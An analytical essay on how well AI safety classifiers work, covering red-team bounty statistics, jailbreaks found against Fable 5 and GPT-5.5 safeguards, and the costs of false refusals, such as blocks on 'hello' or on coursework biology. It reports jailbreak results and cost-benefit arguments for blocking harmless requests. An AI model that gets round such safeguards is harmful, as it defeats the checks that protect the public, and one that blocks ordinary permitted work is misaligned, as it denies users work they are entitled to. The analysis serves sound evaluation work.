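A direct test of the two systems is also inconclusive. They had 14 failures between them, and the final system received 198,000 of the 893,000 attempts, or 22.2%. If the systems were equally strong, each failure would have a 22.2% chance of landing on the final one. The chance that at most one of the 14 would do so is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ = 0.030 + 0.119 ≈ 0.15

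Two equally strong systems would produce a gap this favorable to the new one about 15% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they treat a difference as established.

The test also assumes that both systems faced the same conditions, but Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. Comparing only systems tested under the same rules gives even weaker evidence. The same calculation yields about 0.25 for the exchange classifier against the older pair, and about 0.51 for the final system against the two-stage cascade.

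The evidence is better for judging an answer together with its question, a change that all three newer systems share. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the comparison mixes the two sets of rules and the grouping came after the counts were known. The final system is probably stronger than the older pair, since combining a probe with a classifier also did better in the fixed test on about 7,000 exchanges, but the red-teaming counts alone don't prove it. If the final system had had four failures in 695,000 attempts, the p-value against the older pair would have been about 0.025.

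All these calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, which amount to far fewer separate tests.

### Counting hours

The final system's advantage is less clear when failures are counted per hour of testing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from API logs that testers spent 1,736 hours on it, which works out at 114 attempts an hour. Testers found one failure in that time, so the true rate could be as high as about one every 310 hours. The tester who found it reported 30 hours of work.

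Cunningham and colleagues highlight those 30 hours as the longest time to a first serious failure among the four systems. This comparison favors systems with few failures, because the fastest of 13 successful testers will usually be quicker than the only one. The two-stage cascade's five failures took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the final system's single failure. Testers found four methods that answered all eight questions on the older pair, taking 27 hours on average, and one on the exchange classifier, taking 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that discovery times depend more on the amount of testing than the failure rate does.

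The first-generation prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, went through a similar program. Sharma and colleagues offered 405 invited people up to $15,000 to get answers to ten weapons questions. They estimate the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Finding no such report in 4,720 hours is still consistent with a true rate of one every 1,600 hours. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody answered more than six questions.

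One report in that program did look like a complete success. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, and they did not count the report against the classifier. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve the classifier, but someone auditing the whole service should count it, because a user would have received the text regardless of which part failed.

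### Outside tests of Fable 5 and later models

Anthropic had outsiders test Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before its release in June 2026, and did the same for Fable 5.1 before September. Most of the testers were contractors. Some tested Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same safeguards.

| Tester | Model tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions within hours; some steps of longer tasks after two more days; no reliable completion of whole tasks |
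| Gray Swan, public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two failures, each on one simple task |
| Gray Swan, private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No failures |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days | One method for one hard task; several for simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one task | No failures |
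| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | 11 candidate failures, all disputed by Anthropic |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan, automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 questions and 24 code samples | Useful information on two borderline questions; no working attack code |

None of these testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most tasks in a field, but some of these null results are weak evidence. The private bounty is one of the few tests of Fable 5 itself, but at the public bounty's rate of two failures per 100,000 attempts, its 2,000 submissions would be expected to produce 0.04 failures, and it would have found none 96% of the time. Anthropic points out other limits, including that participants had no API access and so could not automate their work heavily. 10a Labs spent 20 hours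 on Fable 5's safeguards, less than the 30 hours it took to find the only serious failure in the final weapons classifier, although the two systems guard against different things.

In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic predicts that the classifiers will withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Outsiders can check this prediction, but they can't check a recall figure from a private test set. The UK institute's testers got answers to single questions in hours but could not reliably get whole tasks done in the time they had, so whether their results contradict the prediction depends on what counts as withstanding an attack.

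The institute also warned that its testing hours do not measure how strong Fable 5's safeguards are relative to others, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks and had little time. The institute needed about six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request it tested, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A configuration problem then kept it from checking OpenAI's fix. Fable 5 may be several times harder to defeat than GPT-5.5, but two tests with different tasks and deadlines can't establish that.

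### When a failure counts as a failure

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example in the company's own fixed test, but Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate failures on four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allows every request Fable 5.1 answered. In four of the 11 sessions, the testers got working attack code, though not from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic counts none of these as failures because it judges that weaker models would probably do as well on their own. A stricter auditor might count four, because the testers set out to build an attack and finished one with Fable 5.1's help.

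The finding with the largest consequences came from outside these programs. Researchers at Amazon reported that they had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June. When Anthropic tested other models, it found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic classed the failure as minor. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags routine coding work more often. The 99% is recall against one known method, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block new ones.

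The episode exposed the lack of any agreed way to grade a failure. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4, on which each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

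A method that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever its other ratings. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could, but the same behavior would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale improves on raw counts, which count a trick that works on one toy task the same as one that works on every task. But it leaves much to the scorer's judgment, and for now the provider usually does the scoring. Scorers may raise a calculated score but not lower it, which limits leniency only at the last step. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system.

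Policy changes affect failure counts just as they affect recall. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards largely blocked, so much of what Amazon's researchers reported might now count as permitted use. A lower failure count for a newer model can therefore mean stronger safeguards, a looser policy, or both.

### What else moves the failure rate

Critics of effort-based measures can point out that a failure rate depends on the testers as much as on the safeguard, since larger rewards attract better testers. In the later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for methods that worked on every question, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made failures easier to find in the newer systems, so the measured improvement may be an understatement. It is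 unclear whether replacing four questions raised or lowered the measured improvement, because nobody published how hard the new ones were.

The testers' skill is a more serious problem. Bounty testers found no method that answered all eight questions on the two-stage cascade at the required level of detail. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A provider that accurately reported only the bounty result would have misled readers about the system. Interpreting a count of zero requires knowing who the testers were and whether they had the tools a well-funded attacker would have.

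The number of attempts is easy to inflate, too. If one tester had sent the final system another 100,000 trivial variations on a hopeless prompt, its measured failure rate would have dropped by a third. Cunningham and colleagues count only requests from testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused, which excludes people who used the free access for ordinary work but wouldn't exclude the tester with the hopeless prompt. Reporting hours of human work as well as attempts helps, since a script can multiply attempts much faster than hours.

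Despite these faults, effort measures show what happens when a capable person keeps trying, which recall on a fixed set cannot. They are most useful for comparing systems under the same conditions. Testers could do this by assigning the same people at random to the old and new safeguards, with the same questions and rewards. Anthropic does a version of this with an automated attacker, a language model that gets up to 400 calls to break a guarded model on each task. When Anthropic revised the set of tasks for Fable 5.1, it also ran the new set on three earlier models, with eight runs for each model, and found Fable 5.1 about as strong as Fable 5. An automated attacker's skill stays fixed from one test to the next, but it may miss methods that a person would think of, so a safeguard that withstands it could still fail against the UK institute's staff.

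## What do false refusals cost, and who pays?

Repetition helps an attacker get past a filter. It also hurts people with harmless work, because every extra request is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a screening layer wrongly flags a share f of harmless requests, and a session contains n of them. If the flags are independent,

share of sessions with at least one false refusal = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

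Suppose f is 0.05%, the flag rate of Anthropic's final weapons classifier, and every flag was a mistake. An agent, a program that works through a task by calling the model repeatedly, may make 200 requests in a session.

| Requests in the session | Sessions with at least one false refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

With the same classifier at the same setting, someone who asks a chatbot ten questions would run into a false refusal in one session out of 200, while a programmer running an agent would run into one in nearly one session out of ten.

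In practice, flags cluster by user, because a toxicologist makes many similar requests that mention poison, while a tax accountant never mentions it. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a 200-request session contains 0.1 flags on average. If flags come in groups of ten, only 1% of sessions have any, but the people in those sessions will have a very frustrating time.

By the same formula, a per-session rate can correspond to very different per-request rates, depending on how long sessions are. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A rate of 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of requests if a typical session has ten requests, but about 0.026% if it has 200. Anthropic did not give the typical session length. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate for the safeguard against building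 rival AI models as 0.03% of "traffic", which might mean requests, sessions or tokens.

Readers easily confuse these units. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that the safeguards fire around 5% of the time on a person's natural set of queries. For anyone whose sessions run to more than a few messages, that is much worse than the figure Anthropic gave.

### What a false refusal takes away

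The most obvious loss from a false refusal is the answer. A flagged API request gets no answer unless the developer has set up fallback, which Anthropic urged its API customers to do. Anthropic also changed its billing so that in most cases customers would not pay for the tokens of a blocked request. But the token charge is the smallest part of the loss when a developer's product returns nothing to a customer.

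With fallback, the loss is the difference between the two models' answers. Anthropic's benchmark results allow a rough estimate, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of autonomous programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus models finishing the tasks on which Fable's safeguards stepped in. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they reduced the number of tasks completed by about a twelfth. Chance may explain some of the gap. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test, but the standard error on a related science benchmark was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model.

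Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have their own classifiers and automatic switching. When a switch happens, Anthropic charges for the weaker fallback answer at the rate of the model that wrote it. The second model has to process the conversation from the beginning, so Anthropic gives a credit for that extra processing.

False refusals do more harm in longer tasks. A chatbot user can reword a question in ten seconds, but an agent that stops at step 150 of 200 may leave a migration half finished with nobody awake to notice. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic scored Fable as failing every task in which the safeguards intervened. That scoring is about right for an agent that can't recover from a refusal. In the Claude apps, a conversation that is switched to the Opus model after a flag stays there, so a false flag in the second message affects more of the conversation than one in the twentieth.

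Some users respond by using other models. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This is one founder's impression, and the company benefits when customers spread their work over several models. An accurate count of departures would require a provider's records of who left after a block.

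The hardest loss to measure is research that never happens, including research on AI. In one set of independent tests, Fable 5 had a composite pass rate of 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains why nobody can say which model was more capable. Testers can either leave the classifiers on, which measures a service that Anthropic can retune at any time, or turn them off, which measures a model the public can't use. Laboratory research is also lost. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Our chemist could still ask Opus 5, but would not know which molecule Fable 5 would have suggested.

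### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic broadened them in June 2026, citing concern about well-funded groups looking for help with risky research and its models' new ability to do real scientific work. Its example was the adeno-associated virus, which drug developers use to carry gene therapies. Mythos 5 predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did, without training for that task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

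Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and said it expected many false positives. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

As a safety margin, Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very likely innocent, because harmful biology often looks like ordinary biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will therefore miss people who describe a weapon as a medicine. Anthropic acknowledges that a wider margin gives more assurance but also causes more false positives.

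The margin also means that someone who finds a way to shift the classifier's boundary a little will first reach harmless material. Anthropic put the method that Amazon's researchers reported in June in this class, because the testers had got through the filter but only as far as routine defensive work. This is a good argument for having a margin, but it doesn't settle how wide the margin should be. Anthropic has not published anything that would let an outsider work that out, such as how many more harmful requests each widening caught.

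Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterward. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relayed bug reports about a session that contained only the word "hello!" and about a refusal to edit a security architect's résumé. These anecdotes don't show how common the errors were. In a small independent test by seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The results suggest that the errors were common in biology and rare elsewhere.

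Anthropic said it had hidden its safeguard against building rival AI models partly to spare users false positives, according to a statement that Willison reproduced. Its reasoning was that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be broad enough to withstand them, while a hidden one can be narrow and make few mistakes. When Anthropic gave way and made the safeguard visible, a spokesperson warned Fortune that users might see more false positives for a time. If this reasoning is right, disclosure leads to more false refusals. Disclosure still seems worthwhile, because users who know about a false refusal can go to another model instead of unknowingly trusting a bad answer.

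After the export-control suspension, Fable 5 came back on July 1 with the classifier that blocks the Amazon method but also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The later changes all reduced flagging.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Anthropic's figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Under 5% | Sessions with any trigger |
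| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | None; "more often" | Flags on harmless coding requests |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks |
| Early September | Fable 5.1 | Around 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 | All blocks, in early testing on three products |

### What the August update changed

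The 85% reduction that Anthropic reported across its products applied only to biology fallbacks. The reduction in total fallbacks depends on the share that concerned biology, which varies by product.

If biology flags fall by 85% and nothing else changes, total flags fall by 85% times biology's share of them. Suppose biology made up 80% of flags in a chat app and 10% on a developer platform. Total flags would then drop by 68% in the app (0.85 × 0.80) and by 8.5% on the platform (0.85 × 0.10). These shares are hypothetical, but biology's share is probably higher in the app, because people bring their symptoms, lab results and homework to a chat app, while developers mostly bring code, which sets off the cybersecurity classifier. The 85% drop may also differ between products. A drug company using the API asks harder biology questions than a student does, and the update left those blocked.

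If the retrained classifier flags 85% fewer biology requests than the one it replaced, and flags nothing new, then about 85% of the biology flags at launch fell on requests that Anthropic now thinks Fable can safely answer.

Anthropic did not report the new classifier's miss rate, only that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. A provider can cut flags by 85% just by raising the cutoff, which lowers recall. Anthropic did more than that, since it rewrote the rules and retrained on new data. But its diagram shows the classifier's boundary moving toward the harmful side as well as separating harmful from harmless content better, so recall may have fallen somewhat. Reporting the recall of both versions on the same test set would have shown how much of the drop in flags came without a loss of recall.

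In August, the 85% figure referred to biology fallbacks in general, but in the Fable 5.1 announcement it referred to the drop in flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Those two quantities are equal only if nearly all fallbacks came from such requests. Axios listed the 85% among the improvements in Fable 5.1, but Anthropic measured it from Fable 5's launch. Fable 5 already had the new classifier, so someone who moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in September would not have seen that drop.

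The cybersecurity figure for Fable 5.1 has a similar problem. Anthropic described it in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from the looser policy on searching for vulnerabilities. Flags on that work were correct under the old rules, so dropping them lowers the flag rate and makes security staff happier but doesn't mean the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

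For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security reported that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories make up nearly all blocks, and c is the share about cybersecurity, then

0.60 × c + 0.40 × (1 − c) = 0.55

which gives c = 0.75. So by the autumn about three quarters of Fable's blocks in these products concerned cybersecurity, though rounding in the published figures makes that loose. Chaining the figures suggests that biology blocks stand at roughly 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.60). Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, again without a recall figure beside the claim.

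Professionals can get around the remaining blocks through vetted access to Mythos, but they have had to wait for it. In September, only a set of US organizations had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had expanded both verification programs by the time it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An institute with a compliance office can probably get through the application more easily than a lone researcher.

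### Whose harmless words get flagged

Error rates in screening layers vary with how people write and which groups they write about, as well as with topic. Most of the evidence comes from moderation services, which score text for hate or harassment. Social media platforms use these services on posts, and developers also put them in front of chatbots.

Dialect bias was among the first problems that researchers measured. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reports that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers learned this bias from the human labelers, who had marked harmless tweets in that dialect as offensive more often.

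*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services relied heavily on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate, and they missed coded hate against some of the same groups. Changing the cutoff can't fix both problems, because reducing one kind of error increases the other.

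Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a harder test. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models, with Google's older Perspective API for comparison, on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and a majority judged the slur reclaimed in about 59% of posts.

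They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. Nearly every score on the n-word was negative, and the best was 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard, an open system built to screen conversations with AI models, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

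The WildGuard result is less damning than it sounds, because WildGuard was designed for requests to a chatbot and Chance and Chang tested it on free-standing posts. They also had to treat outputs like "unsafe" as "derogatory", though a post can be unsafe for other reasons. With 100 posts per slur, small differences between systems mean little. But agreement on the n-word was low in nearly every system, so the way they converted one system's outputs is unlikely to explain it.

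When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language does not violate its policy, its F1 score for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for almost all posts, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so most of the effect resembled a higher cutoff. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard had no prompt to adjust, so a developer who noticed the errors could not correct them by changing the instructions.

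Measuring such a gap takes many labeled examples from each group, which gets expensive. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of queries by choosing them adaptively. They define the gap as the difference between two groups in how well a system ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. Their method trains two stand-in models that both match the scores seen so far, one with the largest gap that fits the data and one with the smallest. It then queries the texts on which the two models' scores differ most, which narrows the range of possible gaps. It needed 144 queries to estimate the gap within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary balanced sampling.

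That result came from a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. On a commercial model that sorted biographies by profession, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748, but the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 is nearly as large as the gap. The method also needs a numerical score for each text, and Fable's users see only whether a flag occurred. An auditor of Fable would have to compare flag rates instead, which would take more queries.

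### Test sets for over-refusal

In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, one of the public sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It has 250 such prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama 2, Meta's open model, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright when run with Meta's default system prompt.

OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming, which language models produced by rewriting harmful requests. It includes a subset of about 1,000 especially difficult prompts. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too, as one would expect if they differed mainly in their threshold for refusing. *FalseReject* (2025) added some 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, along with model answers that developers can use for training. The newest tests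 tend to be narrower and to run against a complete service, as SecureBio's BioTIER did with OpenAI's models.

These sets are good at finding the kind of mistake they were built to find, but a score on them is not a false-positive rate for real users, because the prompts are all traps. Suppose that 0.5% of a service's harmless requests resemble those traps, and compare two invented filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
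|---|---|---|
| Flags on trap-like prompts | 10% | 5% |
| Flags on ordinary prompts | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Flags on all harmless requests | 0.07% | 0.12% |

Filter B looks twice as good on the benchmark but makes nearly twice as many mistakes in use. Only the provider knows what share of its traffic looks like a trap, and that share differs between a homework app and a security company. The benchmark consists mostly of single messages, so it doesn't measure how the filters affect a 200-step agent or someone whose uploaded file contains the word "anthrax".

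Public prompt sets also become less useful once developers train on them, or on prompts in the same style, because scores then improve faster than the service does. Fresh prompts avoid this but make it harder to compare results over time. Each set also reflects its makers' judgment of which prompts are harmless, so blocking a question about growing a virus for a vaccine may count as a false refusal in that set but as a correct flag under Anthropic's policy.

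### When a false refusal is worth it

Accepting false refusals makes sense if misses are bad enough. Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, as before. Let M be the average harm from one missed request and C the average cost of one false refusal. Then

expected cost per request = b × (1 − R) × M + (1 − b) × F × C

The service in the earlier example handles 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. A narrow filter has 95% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate, and a broad one has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. C is $2, for a few minutes of someone's time. M is $100,000, the average cost of a miss if one missed request in 100,000 contributes to a disaster costing $10 billion. All of these numbers are invented.

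| Assumptions | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| M = $100,000, C = $2 | $510,000 | $300,000 |
| M = $10,000, C = $2 | $60,000 | $210,000 |
| M = $100,000, C = $20 | $600,000 | $2,100,000 |

On the first line, the broad filter is the better choice, even though it wrongly flags 95,000 more requests to catch four more harmful ones. By the same reasoning, blocking a single request is worthwhile when its probability of harm exceeds C / (C + M), which is about one in 50,000 here. The argument for a safety margin is that it can be right to block a request that is 99.99% likely to be innocent.

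The other two lines show how fragile the case is. If M is ten times smaller, the narrow filter is clearly better, and nobody knows M to within a factor of ten. M is also smaller than it first appears, because it should count only the harm that the block prevents. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, which implies that M for that request was close to zero. For biology, Anthropic claims that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities available nowhere else. If that is right, a wide margin in biology is much easier to defend than an equally wide one around routine debugging.

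C also varies by user. For a parent asking about a rash, it may be a few minutes, since Opus will answer well enough. For a laboratory whose project depends on the stronger model, it could be thousands of dollars, plus whatever patients lose if a treatment is delayed. An average hides this variation, and the people with the highest C often do the work that looks most dangerous. Giving them vetted access lowers C without opening the filter to everyone, so the size and speed of the access programs matter as much as the classifier's accuracy.

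Mowshowitz defends the launch with a different comparison. On this view, Anthropic would not have released the model without the broad filter, so the realistic alternative to landing on Opus 5% of the time was getting Opus all of the time, not 1% of the time. By that comparison, a user loses almost nothing when a request falls back to Opus. Mowshowitz also wants the rate brought down to 1% and then to 0.1%.

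This argument is persuasive for June but weakens with each month. Once a better classifier is possible, the alternative to a false refusal is a correct answer from Fable, so the refusal is a real loss again. The argument would also excuse almost any false refusal rate, since a provider can always say it would otherwise have released nothing. It also assumes that a fallback leaves the user no worse off than before, which is not true for someone whose agent stopped halfway through a job or for an API customer who got no answer.

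The formula adds the harm that false refusals do to users and their customers to the harm that a catastrophe would do to the public. The provider sets the cutoff but bears only a little of each. It can lose subscriptions over false refusals, and it can face blame, lawsuits or an export order over a dangerous request it misses. After June 2026 Anthropic had reason to fear a miss more than a complaint, and the classifier it shipped on July 1 flagged more harmless code. Blocks had fallen by November, perhaps because of pressure from customers, which took longer to have an effect.

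## What can an outsider measure by sending test prompts?

An outsider with an ordinary account can measure a false-positive rate on chosen kinds of harmless prompts, but not precision, because precision depends on what everyone else sends. Measuring recall requires sending harmful requests, and the sender can lose their account for doing so.

### A paired test, step by step

Suppose a university wants to know how often Fable would wrongly block its students' coursework questions. A query-only audit could run like this:

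1. Define the population, here the questions that students ask in the university's courses. Decide which ones count as harmless before sending any, because a blocked question can easily start to look suspicious afterward.
2. Sample at random within each subject, taking extra questions from subjects where blocks seem likely. Note each subject's share of all questions.
3. Send each question to Fable and to a control model, in a new conversation each time, with the same settings and in random order.
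4. Send some of the questions again on other days.
5. Save each full response, including any refusal category and the name of the answering model, along with the time, the platform and the version of the client software.
6. Report a rate and an interval for each subject, an overall rate weighted by the subjects' shares, and the dates of the test.

Testers use the control model to identify failures that the screening layer didn't cause, such as those from a garbled question or a broken script. Since customers can't query Fable without its classifiers, testers usually use an Opus model instead. Opus has its own safeguards, and a question that both models refuse may be less harmless than the testers thought.

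The questions on which Fable and Opus differ are the evidence for which one blocks more. If both were equally likely to block a harmless question, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that all of k disagreements go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 6% for five and 3% for six. So six questions that Fable blocks and Opus answers, and none that Opus blocks and Fable answers, are enough to show at the 5% significance level that Fable blocks more of that set. Measuring how much more takes a larger sample.

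Sending every question three times doesn't triple the sample, because a classifier that blocks a question on Monday will probably block it on Tuesday. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, correct for this with

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of runs, m the number of repeats of each item and ρ the correlation between repeats. They audited each of 24 deliberately flawed medical models three times. The three runs always agreed, so their 72 runs were worth only 24. Repeats do show whether the service is consistent. A classifier that reads the answer as well as the question may stop only some attempts, because the answer varies from one attempt to the next.

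Repeating prompts with fallback turned on can make the count inaccurate. Anthropic uses a fingerprint of a conversation's text to keep it on the fallback model for that first hour, so an identical question sent 10 minutes later may never reach Fable.

Turning fallback off avoids this and also ensures that the auditor gets the refusal category. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its open testing software, Inspect, states that the API doesn't report why the first model declined when a fallback model answers. Anthropic's documentation lists that reason as part of the handover marker, so the two sources may describe different versions of the API.

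### Which component refused?

On Anthropic's API, a response blocked by a classifier has the stop reason "refusal", while the main model declines in ordinary text. An auditor can count the stop reasons with a program but has to read the text answers or have another language model read them. Microsoft's Azure service returns more detail. In a post titled *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content filter error*, a customer describes a blocked purchasing query about a gas detection tube for workplace safety. The response listed one category as medium severity and the rest as safe.

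A refusal code shows that a classifier acted but not whether the prompt or the answer triggered it, though the timing of the refusal gives a clue. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 runs of the model on biology tasks in September 2026. On the biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost instantly, so LatchBio suspects the input check caused them. On the other benchmarks, most came partway through the work, typically after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. In 40% of those cases the model had opened a file in a format common for single-cell data, so the file's contents may have triggered the classifier.

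This inference is plausible but loose, because the timing of a block doesn't establish its cause. A block in the middle of a task could have been triggered by the file the agent had just read or by the agent's own analysis.

LatchBio also found that refusal rates depended on the client software. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time inside an agent program called Pi and 16.8% inside Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on everything except the biosecurity tasks. An agent program adds its own instructions and tools to every request, and the classifiers process those too. An audit therefore measures the model and the client together, and auditors using different clients can get very different rates.

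The method can't detect a layer that returns no code, so finding one takes other methods. Fortuin and Fernandez (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, tested Fable 5 while its safeguard against building rival AI models still weakened answers silently. That safeguard never produced a refusal, so it did not appear in their counts. Refusals with no category are a smaller problem because the auditor can count them but can't assign them to a policy.

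An auditor can't rely on the model's stated reasons. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that models explain their behavior confidently, but that these explanations are only clues to what happened. When a separate classifier made the decision, the main model has even less information about the reasons.

### How many prompts it takes

For a flag rate p, the number of random prompts needed to estimate it to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

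n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To estimate p to within half its true value, the auditor sets d to p/2, which reduces the formula to about 15.4 × (1 − p) / p.

| True flag rate | Harmless prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 290 |
| 0.5% | 3,100 |
| 0.05% | 31,000 |
| 0.005% | 307,000 |

Every row uses enough prompts that the classifier would flag about 15, because the number of flags determines the precision of the estimate. The estimate is still rough, since 15 flags in 31,000 prompts are consistent with any true rate from about 0.03% to 0.08%.

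It is easy to overrate a small test that triggers no flags. If the true flag rate is p, the chance of no flags in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a test with no flags in 3,000 prompts shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. A classifier with a flag rate of 0.05%, the rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment, would flag none of 3,000 prompts 22% of the time.

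Checking an improvement to a low rate is harder still. An auditor would need about 94,000 prompts before an update and another 94,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the update had halved a 0.05% rate. Large changes from a high starting rate take far fewer prompts to confirm. If a classifier blocks 60% of college chemistry questions and an update cuts that rate by 85%, about two dozen questions before the update and two dozen after it will show the difference.

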